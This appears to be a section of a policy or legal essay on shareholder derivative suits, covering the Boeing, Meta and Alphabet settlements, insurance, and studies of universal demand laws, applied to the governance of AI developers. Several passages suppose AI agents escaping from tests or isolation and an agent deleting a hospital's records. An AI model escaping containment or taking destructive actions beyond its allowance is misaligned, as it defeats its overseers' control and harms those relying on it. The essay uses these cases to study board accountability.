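Few derivative suits end with a judge deciding, after a trial, whether the directors breached their duties. Shareholders of Boeing, Meta and Alphabet settled before such a ruling. A suit can still affect a company's conduct by exposing internal records, giving insurers a reason to question the board, and producing a settlement with payments and reforms.

### Records and insurers

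The shareholders who sued over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes got the facts they needed by requesting company records under Section 220, as K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) explains. Shapira argues that such records help investors and the public judge a company. Boeing and Facebook at first controlled how the media presented their failures, but such control is harder once a complaint or a judge's opinion quotes board papers.

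Judges also compare companies with their competitors. In the suits over opioids, they noted that other distributors had been much better than Walmart at identifying suspicious orders. A ruling that compared how several AI developers isolate their agents would be very useful to outsiders.

Shapira also thinks these suits make up for some weaknesses of regulators, who rarely hold top executives personally accountable and whom large companies can lobby. Walmart apparently ignored dozens of critical letters that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sent it between 2000 and 2018. When lawsuits piled up, the company turned to its contacts in Washington to head off charges, an approach less likely to work on shareholders' lawyers.

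But a settlement can also keep records private. During the Alphabet case, the company gave the shareholders' lawyers 133,000 documents (more than 1.1 million pages) that Google had produced for the Texas attorney general. Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) shows that the lawyers received the documents under mediation privilege and had to return or destroy them within 60 days of the settlement taking effect. The lawyers had also filed their original complaints under seal.

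Newell, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, explains that Delaware companies cannot reimburse directors for derivative settlements, so directors rely on "Side A" insurance, which pays when the company can't or won't. An insurer that expects to pay for a board's neglect could raise the premium or, before renewing the policy, ask how the board supervises model tests.

It is unclear whether insurers do this for AI safety. Newell advises boards to discuss major risks rigorously, document the discussions and buy enough cover, but he mentions no safeguard that insurers require. Insurance also weakens deterrence, since directors who expect an insurer to pay have less to fear from a suit. This effect may be smaller at private companies, some of which carry little cover for their size.

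### Three settlements

| | Boeing: 737 MAX | Meta: user privacy | Alphabet: antitrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | $237.5 million | $190 million | At least $500 million over up to ten years |
| Who paid | Insurers | Insurers | Alphabet |
| Who received it | Boeing, less legal fees | Meta, less legal fees | Alphabet spends it on its own compliance |
| Main reforms | Directors with safety expertise, an ombudsperson, separate chair and chief executive | Stricter privacy monitoring, protection for whistleblowers, a code of conduct for directors | A new board committee, two management committees, rules on keeping chat messages |
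| Monitoring | The ombudsperson reports to a Boeing executive | Meta's own privacy monitoring | One required update to the board committee; the court can enforce the terms |
| Court approval | Early 2022 | April 2026 | September 2025 |

The crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), so the insurers covered about 1.2% of the loss. Even so, Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders, called the payment the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in Delaware.

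Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety expertise within a year and to have at least three such directors in total. It also had to require in its bylaws that different people serve as chair and chief executive, as Shepardson and Johnson reported for Reuters. According to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*, an ombudsperson would handle complaints from Boeing engineers who work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The ombudsperson programme was to last five years.

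Meta's case followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion but settled for less than 3% of that after one day of testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

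The Meta suit was the first *Caremark* claim to reach trial, and the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). By settling, the shareholders gave up a rare chance to question a founder in public about what he knew.

Under the settlement, Meta must make it harder for managers to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems. The directors' code of conduct covers conflicts of interest and compliance with the law, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It is too early to judge these reforms, but Meta may not keep its agreement with shareholders. In 2019, the FTC fined the company for violating a 2012 agreement with regulators on user data.

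Alphabet's settlement ended claims that its leaders had allowed Google to break antitrust law. It is the largest of the three on paper, requiring Alphabet to spend at least $500 million on its own "global compliance efforts", but it does not require the company to spend more than it would have anyway.

Alphabet's board had to move responsibility for regulatory compliance from its audit committee to a new Risk and Compliance Committee. Senior vice presidents who report to the chief executive must meet at least quarterly to support the new committee, whose responsibilities presumably include compliance with the new AI statutes.

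Google must also preserve chat messages, even if they are edited or deleted, for employees under a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. If engineers were discussing an escaped agent in a chat, a hold would preserve the messages they sent after it began, but not any that had already disappeared.

Most of Alphabet's commitments last at least four years. The board can modify many of them sooner if it concludes in good faith that they harm the company, takes outside legal advice and gives the shareholders' lawyers 30 days' notice. The agreement requires only one progress report, which goes to Alphabet's own directors within 18 months of final approval, or by about the end of March 2027. However, the federal court kept the power to enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*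 (2025).

### Whether Boeing's reforms worked

FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, who represented two funds that sued Boeing, hoped the settlement would help protect the company and the flying public. About two years after the court approved it, a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

By then Boeing's directors were hearing far more about safety than they had before the crashes. The suit does not account for all of this change, because the board had set up its safety committee before the settlement. Better reporting to the board did not stop workers from leaving out four bolts. None of the settlement's main reforms dealt directly with how mechanics record their work, and the ombudsperson was mainly for engineers with duties to the aviation regulator.

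One accident is still weak evidence that the reforms failed. If the reforms cut the chance of a serious manufacturing accident from 20% a year to 10%, the chance of at least one in two years would fall from 36% to 19%. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the reforms halved the risk or did nothing should, after an accident in those two years, put the chance that they did nothing at about 65%.

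### Evidence from laws that restrict suits

Economists have looked for broader evidence in universal demand laws, which 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These laws, like Texas law today, require a shareholder to make a demand on the board before suing, even if the demand would be futile.

Researchers compare how companies changed after their state adopted a law with how companies elsewhere changed over the same period:

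effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without it).

If recalls fell from 10 to 8 per 100 companies in states with the law and rose from 10 to 11 elsewhere, the law's estimated effect would be −2 − 1 = −3 recalls per 100 companies. Because states adopted the law in different years, a recession or a new federal rule is less likely to explain the result.

The finding most relevant to AI safety is about product recalls. In *The Boeing Lesson*, Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues (2024) describe fewer recalls as an unintended consequence of the laws. They write in The Conversation's *Sue me if you can* that companies in states with these laws were about 30% less likely to announce a recall, which they attribute to less willingness to recall hazardous products. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it finds a dangerous capability in a model it has already released.

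Other effects of the laws look more favourable. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* finds that companies invested more in research and development, and produced more valuable patents and more patents in fields new to them. At an AI developer, greater freedom to experiment could lead to better safeguards, or to more dangerous models sooner. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2017) finds that companies also disclosed significantly more.

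The studies contradict one another on social and environmental conduct. Freund, Nguyen and Phan (2023), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility*, find that companies' social responsibility scores fell when it became harder for shareholders to sue. Park, Lange and Jeon (2025), in *How shareholder litigation risk influences firm orientation toward stakeholders*, find that companies did more for employees, communities and the environment when suing became harder. Both findings could be true if the scores measure something other than these efforts.

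The results on greenhouse gases are harder to reconcile. Ahmed and Mertzanis (2025), in *Litigation pressure and pollution*, estimate that emissions at S&P 500 companies were 48% higher after the laws. Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions*, estimate that carbon emissions were 19% lower.

The method may be at fault. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Toynbee, 2021) examined derivative suits against listed US companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no significant effect on the number of suits. Suits were rare in the adopting states both before and after the change. Managers might still have felt safer and behaved differently, so Toynbee and her co-authors also looked at accounting, disclosure, pay and governance. They found some changes, but these could disappear with small adjustments to the statistical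 model, and several had begun before the laws took effect.

The findings on governance have a similar problem. An influential 2019 study by Appel found that after the laws passed, companies adopted more provisions that protect managers from shareholders. Davidoff Solomon, Ahn and Patatoukas (2022), in *Identifying Corporate Governance Effects*, found that only 20 of the 110 companies affected by the laws seemed to have added such provisions, 23 in all. Most of these were takeover defences, and the companies had adopted 16 of the 23 at least a year before the law. Those 20 companies' shares had also done badly, which gave managers another reason to fear a takeover.

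These criticisms show that the laws may be a poor way to measure the effect of derivative suits, not that the suits have no effect. The recall study examines the right kind of conduct, but it relies on the same laws, so its 30% estimate is only suggestive.

### Fees, paperwork and candour

Critics complain that lawyers gain more from derivative suits than shareholders do. In the Meta case, the court awarded the shareholders' lawyers about $53.6 million in fees and $4.4 million in expenses, according to Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy*. That left about $132 million for Meta. But an investor who owned a millionth of the company would have gained only about $132, so hardly anyone would sue if lawyers couldn't be paid from the recovery.

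Judges can also reduce excessive fees. Alphabet had agreed not to oppose a request for $80 million in fees, but the judge awarded $37 million, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

Fees also influence which cases lawyers bring. Newell writes that derivative litigation "follows the money", and the money is now in AI. Shareholders have sued Nvidia's leaders over copyrighted material in its training data. He thinks many such cases resemble placeholders because, apart from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, most of the huge liabilities that plaintiffs predict have not materialised. Few lawyers would sue over a dangerous practice that has not yet cost the company money.

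Another complaint is that the reforms are cosmetic. Alphabet's agreement lets it "take or maintain" various compliance measures, so it can meet some of its obligations by continuing what it already does. Defenders can answer that even a new committee makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them about a problem. That is true, but it matters more for the next lawsuit than for safer conduct. An AI developer's settlement could instead require an outside auditor to report how often agents escape from tests. Meta's child-safety settlement with the states includes an independent auditor.

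Boards may also write their records with a judge in mind. *Duty of Oversight* suggests that good documentation can persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue. Nelles and colleagues recommend detailed records that show an engaged board. But Shapira points out that a paper trail helps regulators trace who knew what and when. Directors who have to record their response to an escaped agent also have a reason to respond. However, Delaware's 2025 law mostly limits shareholders to formal documents, so a careful lawyer can more easily control what they see.

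Fear of lawsuits may also discourage managers from sending the board candid reports about risk. The 2026 Boeing ruling reduces that danger, but it also makes directors who receive many warnings harder to sue.

Shapira also worries that fixing problems after an accident can count against directors in court. In the 2021 Boeing ruling, the judge treated the board's new safety committee as a sign that it had lacked a proper system before. In another case, a court used changes that Walmart had promised in an opioid settlement as evidence against its leaders. Directors might therefore prefer to settle with regulators for more money and fewer reforms. But the same Boeing committee helped the directors win in a later ruling, so directors also have a reason to accept reforms that may hurt them in the current suit but protect them in the next one.

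Shapira thinks the biggest drawback of stricter oversight law is hindsight. Once a judge knows that an aircraft has crashed, ordinary reports can look like obvious warnings. But he thinks critics exaggerate how far liability will spread, because boards have already begun to give compliance more attention.

### Suits and the speed of model releases

A derivative suit usually takes years. Boeing's directors settled more than two and a half years after the second crash. Shareholders first sued Meta's leaders in 2018, according to Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, and the court approved the settlement in April 2026. The Alphabet case took 46 months from the first complaint to final approval.

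A developer that released a new frontier model every four months would release 11 models in the time the Alphabet case took, and at least 21 in the time the Meta case took. By the end of either case, the model that caused the harm would probably be long out of use, and the people who had tested it might have left the company.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. The federal court paused the Alphabet case for about three years while the antitrust cases against Google continued, because those cases would help determine how much the company had lost. Similarly, a suit over an AI agent that deleted a hospital's records might have to wait for the hospital's own claim.

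A late settlement can still recover money and change practices that outlast a single model. Other companies can respond before the case ends. A board that sees a competitor's directors sued over an escaped agent can review its own tests before its next release, and an insurer can ask about those tests at the next renewal.

A settlement can also bar later claims. Alphabet's shareholders gave up any derivative claim arising from the same facts, including claims they did not yet know about, but kept the right to sue over later conduct. If an AI developer settled on those terms over escapes in 2028, and documents surfaced in 2031 showing that the directors had known much more, shareholders could not reopen the case. They could sue over new escapes, and the directors would struggle to argue that nobody had warned them.
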